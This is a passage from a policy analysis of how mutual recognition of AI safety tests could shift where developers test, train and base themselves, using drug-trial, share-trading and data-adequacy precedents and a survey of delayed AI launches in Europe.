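Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries keep control of what matters most to them, such as computing infrastructure or training data, and cooperate where both sides gain. They mention mutual recognition as one form of cooperation. If they are right, some countries will recognise each other's tests but not those of other countries. That would give companies more reason to move than either universal recognition or none.

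They also suggest that President Trump's January 2025 order cancelling earlier safety measures invited companies to move to the United States. But a European developer that moved would still have to follow European rules when selling in Europe. It would also come under a government that can cut off its foreign customers, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### How recognition changes the incentive

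Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish the cost of meeting a requirement from the cost of proving that it has been met. Recognition reduces only the cost of proof. A developer must still make its model safe enough for each market, but it may not have to pay for the same test again. They see this saving as a reason for countries that trade heavily with the EU to admit products with the CE mark without further checks.

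The saving depends on whose tests count:

| What the host countries accept | Effect on where developers work |
|---|---|
| No foreign tests | No reason to move; developers may skip small markets |
| Tests from one country with strict rules | Testing moves to that country |
| Tests from a country with lax rules as well | Testing moves to the lax country, especially for risky models |
| Tests by any qualified evaluator, wherever it works | Little reason to move |

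If no country accepts foreign tests, the cost of entering a market is the same for every developer. At $8 million a test and four releases a year, testing for each market costs $32 million a year. A developer that expects to earn $20 million there before paying for tests will stay out or offer only one of its four models. A small country that wants the newest models therefore has more to gain from accepting foreign tests than a large country does.

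### When a move pays for itself

A developer that wants its tests recognised should move an activity if

n × S > M + n × R

S is the amount it saves each year on repeat tests, and n is the number of years it expects recognition to last. M is the one-off cost of the move, and R is the extra yearly cost of working in the new country.

Suppose a developer releases four models a year in three countries, each of which requires its own $8 million test of each model. If all three accept tests from one recognised country, the developer saves 3 × 4 × $8 million, or $96 million a year.

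The table compares this saving with the cost of five possible moves. All the figures are invented.

| What moves | One-off cost | Extra cost per year | Time until the move pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, to rented data centres | $10 million | $20 million | Under 2 months |
| Testing team | $20 million | $10 million | About 3 months |
| Legal seat | $100 million | $10 million | About 14 months |
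| Research staff | $300 million | $50 million | About 6.5 years |
| Training, to a new data centre of the developer's own | $10 billion | None | About 104 years |

A developer will choose the cheapest way to get its tests recognised. If the three countries accept any test done in the recognised country, the developer needs only to move its testing there or hire a laboratory there. If they accept only tests of companies incorporated there, it will consider moving its legal seat, perhaps to an office with a handful of staff. It has a reason to move its training only if recognition depends on where the model was trained, and even then it would rent chips there before building a data centre.

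The result would be different for a company that was already planning to build a data centre, because only the difference in cost between the two possible sites would matter. If the site in the recognised country cost $150 million more, two years of savings would cover the difference. Recognition is therefore much more likely to affect where companies build new data centres than to make them move existing ones.

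The saving also depends heavily on the price of a test. At $1 million a test, the developer saves only $12 million a year, and moving the testing team takes ten years to pay for itself. If the three countries still require some local tests, the saving shrinks further. But repeat tests may delay releases. If each release reached each country a month late and each delay cost the developer $10 million in profit, recognition would be worth another $120 million a year. The developer could avoid most of that loss by running all the tests at the same time before launch.

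### What an expiry date changes

An expiry date reduces n. If recognition lasts one year with no chance of renewal, the developer saves $96 million. Moving its legal seat would cost $110 million in that year, so it should stay where it is. Over two years, the move would cost $120 million and save $192 million. Moving the testing team is worthwhile in either case.

Renewal makes n harder to estimate. If a one-year decision has the same chance r of renewal every year, and ends for good the first time it is not renewed, it lasts on average

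1 / (1 − r)

years. With a 50% chance of renewal, recognition lasts two years on average, and the expected saving is $192 million. With a 90% chance, it lasts ten years and saves $960 million. That would be enough to justify moving the research staff, at $300 million for the move and $500 million in extra running costs.

An expiry date therefore does little to discourage moves if everyone expects the government to renew the decision. A developer may still be more cautious than these averages suggest, because if recognition ended after the first year, it would have moved its researchers for $96 million in savings and might have to keep paying the higher running costs or pay to bring them back.

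### What happens if a host recognises a lax country

Suppose a host recognises two foreign countries. In the strict country, a test costs $8 million and finds 70% of serious hazards. In the lax one, it costs $2 million and finds 30%. A developer that releases four models a year saves $24 million by testing in the lax country, and its models are more likely to pass.

Developers who suspect that their models would fail a good test have the most to gain from choosing the lax country. The host may therefore underestimate the danger if it assumes that the models tested in each country are equally risky on average. If 2% of the models tested in the strict country have a serious hazard and 30% of those pass, then 0.6% of all models tested there are hazardous and pass. If developers of risky models favour the lax country, so that 4% of the models tested there have a serious hazard, and 70% of those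 pass, the figure is 2.8%.

The strict country might respond by making its own test easier, so that its laboratories keep their customers. This would be a race to the bottom, in which countries lower their standards to attract business. Bradford notes that research has discredited many assumptions behind this idea, and that trade has often pushed standards up instead. In the cases she describes, however, a large market applies its strict rules to everything sold there, an advantage that a host gives up when it accepts lax foreign tests.

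EU privacy enforcement gives some idea of the danger. Ireland's regulator has significant responsibility for supervising Facebook and Google, largely because both have their European headquarters there. According to Lancieri and colleagues, technology companies prevented enforcement by capturing the regulator, so that it came to serve their interests. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 finding by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. But the regulator may have been slow because it had too few staff, rather than because it was captured. Companies also had a reason besides lenient enforcement to choose Ireland, which had a corporate tax rate of 12.5%.

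A lax country can also gain recognition indirectly. If the host accepts every model that the strict country approves, and the strict country accepts the lax country's tests, the host ends up relying on weak tests. An AI regulator could close this gap by accepting only tests that the recognised laboratory had run itself, much as Britain's medicines regulator does.

Some developers would choose the strict test anyway, because customers cannot easily judge the safety of an AI product and a respected certificate may help to sell it. Siegmann and Anderljung note that the EU's CE mark serves as a sign of quality in Australia and New Zealand. A bank buying an AI system might pay more for one that had passed the strict test, but someone using a free chatbot probably would not ask where its developer had tested it.

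### Heavier duties for training at home

A country can accidentally discourage developers from training models at home. Suppose it accepts foreign tests of models trained abroad but requires an additional $8 million test by its own intelligence agency for models trained domestically. A developer with four releases a year would then pay $32 million more a year to train in the country than to train abroad and sell the same models there. An Australian parliamentary committee has made a similar proposal, which would give the government early access to frontier models trained in Australia.

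A developer that already trains abroad can avoid this cost by staying there, and one choosing a site for a new data centre can do so by building elsewhere. The duty could therefore deter new investment even if it were far too small to drive out a company that had already built in the country.

A country's other advantages, such as cheaper electricity, could outweigh the burden of its testing rules. A data centre that draws 500 megawatts all year uses about 4.4 million megawatt-hours of electricity. If electricity were $10 per megawatt-hour cheaper in the country with the stricter rules, the developer would save about $44 million a year, more than the extra tests cost. The burden would outweigh the savings if giving officials early access to models delayed each release by two months, or if the developer feared that officials might leak its secrets.

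The government may have good reasons for wanting early access. Local thieves and spies could try to steal a model trained in the country, and the government's own agencies are well placed to examine it. The government could keep its early access and remove most of the deterrent to training there by counting the agency's test towards the evaluation that every developer must complete before release. A developer that trained at home would then pay for one test instead of two.

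### Recognising good evaluators instead of certain countries

A host can remove most of the incentive to move by accepting tests from any evaluator that meets its standards, wherever the evaluator or the developer is based. The Brazilian developer could then hire a qualified laboratory in São Paulo, or bring in testers from Singapore, and use the report in all three host countries. It would save the same $96 million a year without moving. The EU's code of practice already takes this approach to external evaluators, since its conditions concern their skills and independence.

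The host must be able to judge laboratories worldwide, which is more work than approving a few countries. Small countries could share the work by using a common list of accredited laboratories. If the list included only laboratories from countries with a treaty, a good laboratory in a country without one would still lose its customers to laboratories abroad.

Developers could also look for the most lenient approved laboratory instead of the most lenient country. If one of five approved laboratories is lax and developers can choose freely, that laboratory may test most of the risky models. If the regulator assigns laboratories at random, the lax laboratory will test about a fifth of them. The regulator could also publish how often later tests find hazards that each laboratory missed, and remove a laboratory that does badly.

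The developer's location still matters if its government restricts access to the model. An approved laboratory in London cannot test an American model without access to it, so an American developer might have to hire a laboratory in the United States. A developer elsewhere could choose among all the laboratories on the list. If American restrictions became frequent, that wider choice could become a reason to train models outside the United States, even if every host country treated all qualified evaluators alike.

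## What recognition did to the location of activity in medicines, finance and data

If developers weigh the savings from recognition against the cost of moving, they will probably move their testing long before they move their researchers or head offices. Companies in other industries have faced similar choices. Drug companies test medicines abroad for the American market, stock traders have lost and regained access to foreign exchanges, and the EU has ruled that some countries protect personal data well enough to receive it from Europe. In each case something else was changing at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much recognition contributed to the movement.

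### Foreign drug trials for the American market

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and effective, mainly through trials on people. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), a company must file an application with the FDA before starting a trial in the United States, but not before a trial held entirely in other countries. It can still submit the foreign results, even if it has no American data. The trial must have followed Good Clinical Practice, a standard for running and recording trials and protecting participants. The company must also supply largely the same information that the FDA would have required before an American trial.

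The FDA accepts foreign test results but not foreign approvals. Its own reviewers analyse the data through the same process wherever the trial took place. The EU, Japan and the United States share a guideline on Good Clinical Practice, which makes it easier for reviewers in one to rely on trials in another.

The US health department's inspector general examined the applications that the FDA approved in the 2008 fiscal year. The office could use 121 of the 129 applications with clinical trial data, because the FDA could not find the other eight.

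| Measure | Foreign share |
|---|---|
| Applications with at least some foreign data | 80% |
| Applications with only foreign data | 8% |
| Trial sites | 54% |
| Trial participants | 78% |

The figure for participants is unusually high because of one trial in Sweden, which enrolled almost 83,000 people. Without that trial, the foreign share would be about 69%. For drugs alone, excluding vaccines and other biological products, the share was 57%.

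The use of foreign sites had been growing for years. The foreign share of doctors and scientists running FDA-registered trials more than doubled between 1998 and 2008. Twelve of 18 FDA reviewers told the inspector general's office that companies were using more foreign data.

Acceptance made this growth possible, since few companies would run a trial abroad for American approval if the FDA ignored the results. But the FDA already accepted foreign data before 1998, so acceptance alone cannot explain why the share doubled over the next decade. The HHS Office of Inspector General mentions other reasons: trials cost less in many countries, a company can finish a large trial sooner by recruiting from a larger population, and some countries may require a local trial before they approve a medicine.

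Low cost does not fully explain the choice of foreign sites either, because 60% of them were in Western Europe. Central and South America had 7% of the foreign sites but 26% of the foreign participants. Without the Swedish trial, the region's share of participants rises to about 40%, ahead of Western Europe's 35%. Companies seem to have gone there especially for large trials, but the figures do not show whether lower costs or faster recruitment mattered more.

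The audit covers one year of approvals and cannot show how many trials would have stayed in the United States if the FDA had refused foreign data. It also counts sites and participants, not laboratories or head offices. A company in New Jersey that hires doctors in Lima to run a trial may do all its laboratory research in New Jersey.

The FDA inspected a smaller share of foreign sites (45 of 6,485, or 0.7%) than of American ones (102 of 5,459, or 1.9%). Peru had the fourth-largest number of participants, more than 13,600, but the FDA inspected no site there for these applications. Foreign regulators sometimes did their own inspections but did not have to share what they found. An AI regulator could end up in the same position if it accepted tests from many countries without paying for more inspectors.

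AI developers have less reason than drug companies to test abroad. A drug trial may need thousands of patients, while most AI tests need only the model, a set of tasks and some computers. The closest parallel to a drug trial is a study of whether a model helps volunteers do something dangerous, because it needs many paid participants. If regulators accepted these studies from any country, developers might well run them where costs are lower and keep the rest of their testing at home.

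### Sintilimab, a drug tested only in China

In February 2022, the FDA consulted a committee of outside cancer experts on sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly. The application relied on ORIENT-11, a trial conducted only in China. Such committees normally weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, but according to Morrison Foerster's *FDA's Loud and Clear Message*, the FDA asked this one only whether to require further trials to show that the results applied to American patients and medical practice. The committee voted 14 to 1 in favor of requiring them.

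NRI Digital's *FDA Approval* lists the three conditions for approval based solely on data from one foreign country. The data must apply to the American population and medical practice, the investigators must be of recognised competence, and the FDA must be able to check the data through inspection or other suitable means.

The FDA told the committee that the central issue in the vote was whether data from a single foreign country applied to Americans, according to Mezher (2022) in *FDA officials, advisors cast doubt on foreign-only clinical strategy*. But the trial also had faults that had little to do with China. Harpreet Singh, who directed the FDA division in charge, said it could not have taken place in the United States because the comparison group received substandard chemotherapy, according to Targeted Oncology's *FDA's ODAC Votes No to Approval of Frontline Sintilimab*. American patients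 already had approved treatments that helped them live longer. An American trial with the same comparison group would probably have been rejected too.

The companies had also involved the FDA very late. Targeted Oncology reports that Innovent had consulted only Chinese regulators. The Cancer Letter's *In a 14:1 vote, ODAC nixes a PD-1 drug developed in China* (2022) adds that the company had not filed the usual application for an experimental drug in the United States or asked the FDA about its initial plan. The FDA had cited 25 drugs in this debate, many of them developed only in China, like sintilimab. The agency did not have to follow the committee's advice, but it did, and declined to approve sintilimab the following month.

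The decision gave companies a reason to include American patients in their trials, but little reason to move a laboratory from China to Boston. Most companies were already combining data from several places. In the inspector general's sample, 87 of the 121 applications had both American and foreign data, and only ten relied on foreign data alone.

If an American regulator asked a laboratory in Shanghai for extra AI tests in English, the laboratory could run them without moving. A requirement to test a drug on American patients has a much stronger effect on location, because the company has to find hospitals in the United States.

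The history of sintilimab also gives developers a reason to speak to foreign regulators before testing begins. A developer that learns the host's requirements only after testing may have to repeat the tests, even if the host is willing to accept tests done abroad.

### Trials under the EU's Clinical Trials Directive

While the FDA made it possible to test medicines abroad, the EU's Clinical Trials Directive of 2001 made it harder to test them within the EU. The directive, which member states had to apply from 2004, required a company to obtain separate approval from the national authority and a favourable opinion from an ethics committee in each country where it ran a trial. In 2012, the European Commission reported that applications for trials in the EU had fallen by about a quarter between 2007 and 2011.

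The directive covered only trials run in Europe, so a company could avoid it by running its trial in Brazil. The company could still seek approval to sell the medicine in Europe, as long as the trial met comparable ethical standards.

The fall in applications does not prove that companies left because of the directive, and the Commission did not blame the directive alone. The figures start three years after the new rules took effect, and the period includes the financial crisis, when companies and public funders had less money for research. Applications are also an imperfect measure of activity, because one large trial can replace several small ones. The repeated paperwork is still a plausible cause, and in 2014 the EU adopted a regulation that lets a company submit a single application for several member states.

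A similar rule for AI tests would probably have a stronger effect, because a developer could often run a test from an office abroad the next week. A hospital trial is much harder to move once doctors have recruited patients.

### Where trading in Swiss shares went

Since January 2018, EU investment firms have not been allowed to trade EU-traded shares on a foreign exchange unless the EU has recognised that country's rules as equivalent, as Bruegel's *The consequences of Switzerland’s lost equivalence status* (2019) explains. The Commission recognised Swiss exchanges for one year, then for another six months, and made further extensions depend on progress towards a wider EU-Swiss agreement. The talks stalled, and recognition lapsed on 30 June 2019.

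By itself, the lapse would have kept EU firms from trading the largest Swiss companies' shares in Zurich. The Swiss government had prepared a countermeasure, which it activated the next day, according to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025). The measure stopped EU exchanges from trading most Swiss shares. The EU's restriction didn't cover shares that no longer traded in the EU, so EU firms could keep trading them in Zurich.

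About 30% of trading in Swiss shares had taken place on EU venues, according to Global Trading's *Minimal Disruption In Swiss Equity Trading Volumes, So Far* (2019). These venues removed more than 300 shares on 1 July. In the first week, total trading was only slightly lower than in the month before, and much of it had already moved to the Swiss exchange. Bruegel compared trading volumes in Zurich with those in Amsterdam and Paris and found in late July that Zurich's had stayed within their earlier range.

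The longest series of figures comes from Reuss (2020), who headed the Swiss exchange. *Finding a New Balance* compares trading in Swiss shares with trading in the shares of five leading EU indices, so that general market news does not distort the result. Reuss found that all the trading on rival venues had moved to his exchange and that total trading had not fallen. If the exchange went from about 70% of this trading to nearly all of it, its business grew by more than 40%.

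Traders disagree about whether the change made trading more expensive. According to Reuss, the gap between buying and selling prices on the Swiss exchange hardly changed, and investors could trade larger amounts at the best price. During the market turmoil of March 2020, the gap stayed narrower and recovered faster in Zurich than on other large European exchanges. Reuss concedes that better technology or other countries' bans on short selling may have contributed to these results.

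The trading firm Virtu Financial, however, found that the loss of recognition had reduced investors' choices and raised their costs, Swissinfo reports. It had analysed $36 billion of trades in Swiss shares over the eight months to August 2019. Only about two of those months came after the change, while Reuss had more than a year of data. But Reuss's exchange gained from the loss of its competitors, so he had an interest in showing that investors had not suffered.

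The measure also had drawbacks that trading volumes do not show. Loyens & Loeff's *Look back* reports that Swiss companies could no longer add a listing in the EU and that the measure complicated cross-border mergers. It remained in force against the EU until 1 May 2025. By then the EU had narrowed its own restriction enough to make the measure unnecessary, but it still had not recognised the Swiss exchanges again.

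Trading in Switzerland increased after the EU let its recognition lapse, although the lapse alone would probably have reduced it. Nobody can precisely separate the effect of the lapse from that of the Swiss countermeasure, because the countermeasure took effect as soon as recognition ended.

Switzerland could respond this way because it controlled where its companies' shares traded. A government that controls access to its developers' AI models has a similar power. If the EU stopped accepting American tests, the US government could bar European testers from American models. European regulators might then have no foreign evaluation they accepted and no way to carry out their own.

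But an AI developer could not change testing laboratories in a day. The Swiss exchange was already trading the same shares and had enough capacity for the extra orders. A new testing laboratory would first need secure access to the model, and the tests might then take weeks.

### From London to Amsterdam

The same EU restriction affected London when Britain's post-Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020, because the EU had not recognised British share-trading venues as equivalent. The EU's markets regulator had announced in March 2019 that EU firms would have to trade certain shares in the EU or on equivalent venues, even if most trading in them took place in London, according to Global Trading. The regulator later exempted 14 British shares, but not the shares of EU companies.

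In January 2021, trading in EU shares left London almost overnight, and Amsterdam overtook it as Europe's largest share-trading centre. Several companies with London venues had opened Dutch ones in preparation, so much of the business moved between venues with the same owner.

London's total for January was also low because Swiss shares had not yet returned. Britain's recognition of Swiss exchanges took effect on 3 February, and UK venues could resume trading Swiss shares that day, according to the State Secretariat for International Finance. Comparing the two cities in January alone therefore exaggerates the effect of the EU's decision on London.

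The movement of trades is weak evidence about where jobs went. A fund manager in Paris could send an order to a Dutch venue instead of a British one without moving, and the Dutch venue's programmers could stay in London. Banks did move some staff to the EU and set up companies there after Brexit, but largely because they had lost their general right to serve EU clients from London. Those jobs would probably have moved even if the EU had recognised British share-trading venues. Euro derivatives clearing mostly stayed in London, and the EU kept renewing its recognition of British clearing houses.

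An AI evaluator could respond to a similar rule much as the London venues did. If the EU accepted only tests from laboratories in its territory, a British evaluator could open a small office in Amsterdam, sign its reports there and leave most of its researchers in London. The EU would gain a few jobs and perhaps easier access to the records. If it wanted the researchers too, it would have to require the testing itself to be done in the EU, which would raise the cost of each test.

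### Personal data and digital trade

An adequacy decision lets companies send Europeans' personal data abroad without the standard contracts or binding company rules they would otherwise need. Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2025) write in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* that a company relying on such contracts or rules may need data specialists and outside auditors, and new contracts whenever it changes how it uses the data. These fixed costs are hardest for small companies to bear.

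The published version of *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026) covers the 14 adequacy decisions from 2000 to 2020. It estimates that adequacy increased digital trade between the EU and the recognised countries by 7–9% compared with non-digital trade. Worldwide exports of digitally delivered services grew by about 8% a year between 2005 and 2022, so the effect is roughly equal to one year's growth.

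The estimate comes from a gravity model, which economists use to predict how much two countries trade with each other. In simplified form, the model is

trade = exp(b × A + other factors)

A is 1 if an adequacy decision is in force between the two countries and 0 if not. The other factors include lasting ties between the countries, such as a common language, and anything that changes either country's exports or imports in a given year. The coefficient b measures what adequacy adds. If b is 0.083, trade is multiplied by exp(0.083), which makes it about 8.7% higher.

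The result depends on what is compared. The table converts some of the coefficients in the 2025 manuscript into percentages. The narrow definition of digital trade covers telecommunications, information technology, publishing, broadcasting and electronic equipment, while the broad one adds services such as finance, health and education.

| What the model measures | Effect for countries other than the US | Effect for the US |
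|---|---|---|
| Total digital trade, narrow definition | 2%, not statistically significant | 8%, significant |
| Digital compared with non-digital trade, narrow definition | 9%, significant | 8%, weakly significant |
| Digital compared with non-digital trade, broad definition | 3%, not significant | −1%, not significant |

Ferracane and colleagues prefer the comparison with non-digital trade because it uses information from every industry. That is reasonable, but a government that wants to know whether recognition increased its digital exports would also want to see a clear effect on the total, and the model shows no clear effect outside the United States. An earlier version, *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023), gave a wider range of 6–14%.

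The EU may also have chosen countries whose digital trade would have grown anyway. The Commission considers its overall political relationship with a country when deciding whether to discuss adequacy, and friendly countries tend to trade more. However, Ferracane and colleagues found no significant difference in digital trade between recognised and other countries in the five years before a decision. They also allowed each pair of countries its own long-term trend.

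Trade agreements may matter more than adequacy. In the comparison with non-digital trade, agreements with binding data protection rules were associated with about 39% more digital trade. This figure is also uncertain, because the agreements had no significant effect on total digital trade.

Adequacy may also increase trade between the recognised countries themselves, since they can pass Europeans' data to one another. Ferracane and colleagues found this effect only when the recognised countries included the United States. Its size varied by country. A later study, *International regulatory cooperation and services trade* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026), estimates that adequacy raised exports of digitally deliverable services to other recognised countries by about 28% for Argentina and 11% for Uruguay. The effect could take five years or more to develop fully.

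These studies measure trade, which doesn't show whether activity moved from one country to another. Argentina's exports could have grown because local companies hired more programmers, a foreign company opened an office in Buenos Aires, existing staff found more customers abroad, or a multinational changed which of its subsidiaries sends the invoice.

Recognition can remove a reason for companies to move. If an Argentine company can handle European data from Buenos Aires, it does not need an office in Madrid to do so.

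Governments also responded to the prospect of an adequacy decision. Argentina and Uruguay reformed their data protection systems with one in mind, and their experience helped other countries in the region develop their own standards, according to Ferracane and colleagues. If AI regulators offered recognition to any country with competent testers and sound rules, some governments might build a testing institute to qualify. Developers in those countries would then have less reason to go abroad.

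Companies also had to adjust when recognition ended suddenly. More than 4,500 American companies relied on the Safe Harbor arrangement when the EU's top court struck it down in 2015. As a possible explanation for an odd result in their model, Ferracane and colleagues mention a drop in digital exports afterwards and a recovery the next year, when a new arrangement replaced Safe Harbor. If they are right, a short gap in recognition can reduce trade before companies have time to move anything.

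### Mutual recognition and excluded countries

Governments use recognition more often for goods than for data. A mutual recognition agreement spares manufacturers in the two countries a second test. A manufacturer in a third country still has to pay for both tests, which puts it at a new disadvantage.

Suppose factories in Japan and Vietnam each make a machine for $96, testing it for the European market adds $5, and both sell it for $101. If the EU accepts Japanese tests and the Japanese price falls to $97, some European buyers will switch from the Vietnamese machine to the Japanese one. Vietnamese exports fall even though neither the Vietnamese machine nor the rules for it have changed. Europe may import more machines in total, but some of Japan's added sales would otherwise have gone to Vietnam.

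Trade studies can miss this harm because they compare recognised countries with excluded ones. A gap of about 8% could arise because digital exports from recognised countries rose by 4% and those from excluded countries fell by 4%, or because exports from recognised countries rose by 8% and those from excluded countries did not change. The figures for adequacy therefore do not show how much of the additional trade was new rather than diverted from excluded countries.

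If the EU accepts any product tested in Japan, a Vietnamese manufacturer can recover some of its loss by sending its machine to a Japanese laboratory. If the agreement covers only products made in Japan, the manufacturer would have to move production there, which costs far more.

### Which activities moved, and how fast

| Case | What moved or changed | How fast | Cost of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
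| Drug trials for the American market | Trial sites and patients | Over a decade or more | Moderate; companies can hire doctors abroad |
| Drug trials under the EU directive | Fewer applications in the EU; the cause is uncertain | Over several years | Moderate before a trial starts, high afterwards |
| Swiss shares, 2019 | Trades moved to the Swiss exchange | At once | Low; the exchange already traded the shares |
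| EU shares, 2021 | Trades moved from London, many to Amsterdam | Almost at once, after long preparation | Low for traders; some operators opened new venues |
| EU adequacy decisions | Digital trade grew relative to other trade | Five years or more for the full effect in one study | Not measured; companies did not have to move |

Activities moved fastest when people could move them by sending an order to a different computer. Having a destination ready and a date known in advance also helped. Drug trials moved more slowly because companies had to find hospitals and doctors, and because much of the attraction was a supply of patients that became more important over time.

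AI testing is probably easier to move between countries than a drug trial, but harder than a share trade. A developer can give a foreign laboratory access to a model within days, but the laboratory needs people who can write good tests, and there are few of them. If only one country's tests counted, its laboratories might soon have more orders than their staff could handle. Developers would then have to wait, or the laboratories would hire testers from abroad, so some researchers might move even though the developers stayed where they were.

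None of the studies shows a company moving its head office or research to gain recognition. This is limited evidence that such moves did not happen, because the studies counted patients, trades and exports and did not look for them. If a drug company opened a research centre near a foreign hospital after ten years of running trials there, for instance, the audit of American approvals would not have recorded it.

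Some of these moves are also easier to reverse than others. London could resume trading Swiss shares the day recognition took effect, because its venues and traders were still there. A country that loses its AI testing for five years may find it harder to recover, since its testers will have taken other jobs and staff at laboratories abroad will know the newest models better.

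## Where AI developers have moved, split or withheld their work

AI companies have released many models and features later in Europe than in the United States, and have kept some out of Europe. Where the cause is known, it has usually been privacy or competition law rather than a safety evaluation. Much less is known about companies moving. OpenAI warned of departures from Europe and California while lawmakers there were debating AI rules, but it stayed in both.

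### How often models arrive late

In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%.

The researchers used public sources to find the most likely cause in 68 cases. This number seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places. They tentatively attribute 56 of the cases to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to have met more obstacles than text models. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

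The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period studied, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data ended. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could still create barriers, according to Figueiredo (2026). Public sources are also biased towards the reasons companies prefer to give. For example, a company that is short of chips may find it easier to blame EU regulation for a delay.

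The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, yet more models were late in the EU. The AI Act, which has no British counterpart, is unlikely to be the main reason, because its duties did not yet apply for most of the period. GovAI points to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance from regulators there on how data protection rules apply to language models. If that is right, a regulator can delay a release just by leaving its requirements unclear.

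Meta released about 26% of its models late or not at all in the EU, the highest share of the four companies. Delays have become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model was late in either place. Some models went only to selected organisations, and in June American export controls briefly made two Anthropic models unavailable to everyone. The researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now do more than European regulation to keep advanced AI out of Europe.

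The EU's most notable wait was for Claude 3 Opus in 2024, then the highest-ranked model in the world. Europeans got the model in Anthropic's web app 71 days after Americans did, but software developers in Europe could use it through the API from the first day. A required safety test of the model would have delayed both the app and the API.

### Delays under privacy and competition law

Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator expressed concerns, according to the think tank CEPA. Bard became available there that July, just under four months after its American launch. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of deliberately delaying products to discredit the rules, while the companies say they are being prudent.

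OpenAI's video generator Sora also reached Europe late. Fortune (2025) blamed Europe's strict laws for its absence from the EU and the UK in January 2025. Sora launched in both at the end of February, less than three months after its American launch. The AI Act probably didn't cause the delay, since the UK, where the Act doesn't apply, also had to wait.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, a family of models released for public download in September 2024, gives people living in the EU and companies based mainly there no rights to the versions that handle images. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation for the exclusion, at a time when it was in dispute with privacy regulators over training on users' posts. Europeans could still use products that companies elsewhere built with these models.

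Meta's clause gave start-ups a reason to move their headquarters, because a French company could not build on the image models, while a British competitor could build on them and sell the result in Paris. No EU law required this difference, and Meta could have ended it by deleting the clause.

The largest dispute of 2026 concerns Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant. In June, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that the assistant would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU that year. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open up to rivals. According to Apple, EU regulators wanted it to give any competing assistant almost unlimited access to a user's phone as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple proposed an intermediary to control this access and asked to introduce it over 18 months.

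The Commission refused Apple's request. Its spokesperson said that Apple had simply asked for an exemption and that the decision to withhold the assistant was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. The two sides disagree about whether Apple wanted a safe transition or a way around the law, but neither blames a safety evaluation.

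The availability of Siri AI suggests that the DMA, rather than the AI Act, is keeping it off iPhones in the EU. People in the EU can use it on a Mac, where Apple does not face the same DMA duties, whereas the AI Act applies to a model on either device. Britons can use it on their iPhones, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. ITPro mentions the AI Act's transparency rules as a possible source of friction, but those rules would also apply to Macs.

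ITPro also reports that Siri AI is unavailable in China, where Apple says it is working through regulatory requirements. A safety review is a more plausible cause there, because China requires a government security assessment for many public AI services. However, that assessment mostly covers political content, and Apple has not specified which requirements it means.

In early November, Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones and Apple gave no release date, according to the German site iphone-ticker.de in *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*. It is the second such delay (The Next Web, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026). The first ended in spring 2025, about five months after Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, launched in the United States.

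### The assistants of autumn 2026

In October 2026, Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* reported that three new AI assistants, Siri AI, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU. Muse and dots are agents that carry out tasks on their own virtual computers. These launches are a better test of the AI Act than the GovAI data because all three came after the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

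OpenAI introduced its AI agents, called dots, in late September and extended them about two months later, on 2 December, to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), described dots as faster and more reliable than before and did not mention regulation.

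The AI Act may have contributed to the delay, because an agent that logs in to websites and sends emails raises different risks from a chatbot, and OpenAI may have needed to assess them before the European launch. But the UK and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, had to wait too. A shortage of computing power is also plausible. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, was straining its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*). Constantin adds that Astra had no EU data zone, an option that keeps customers' data in Europe. This implies that Europeans could already buy Astra itself, so a missing evaluation of the model probably did not hold up dots.

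*OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Muse had not reached European consumers by 3 December, nearly three months after its launch. Anthropic's Claude Duet had not reached them either, but it had been available elsewhere for only six weeks, and only as a research preview.

A company may also have ordinary business reasons for launching a product in one country several months before another. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States six months before it brought them to 31 European countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). Advertisements do not need a test for hacking or biological weapons, and companies often try new products at home first.

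| Product | Late or missing in | Reason given or reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | EU | Privacy law | Arrived after just under four months |
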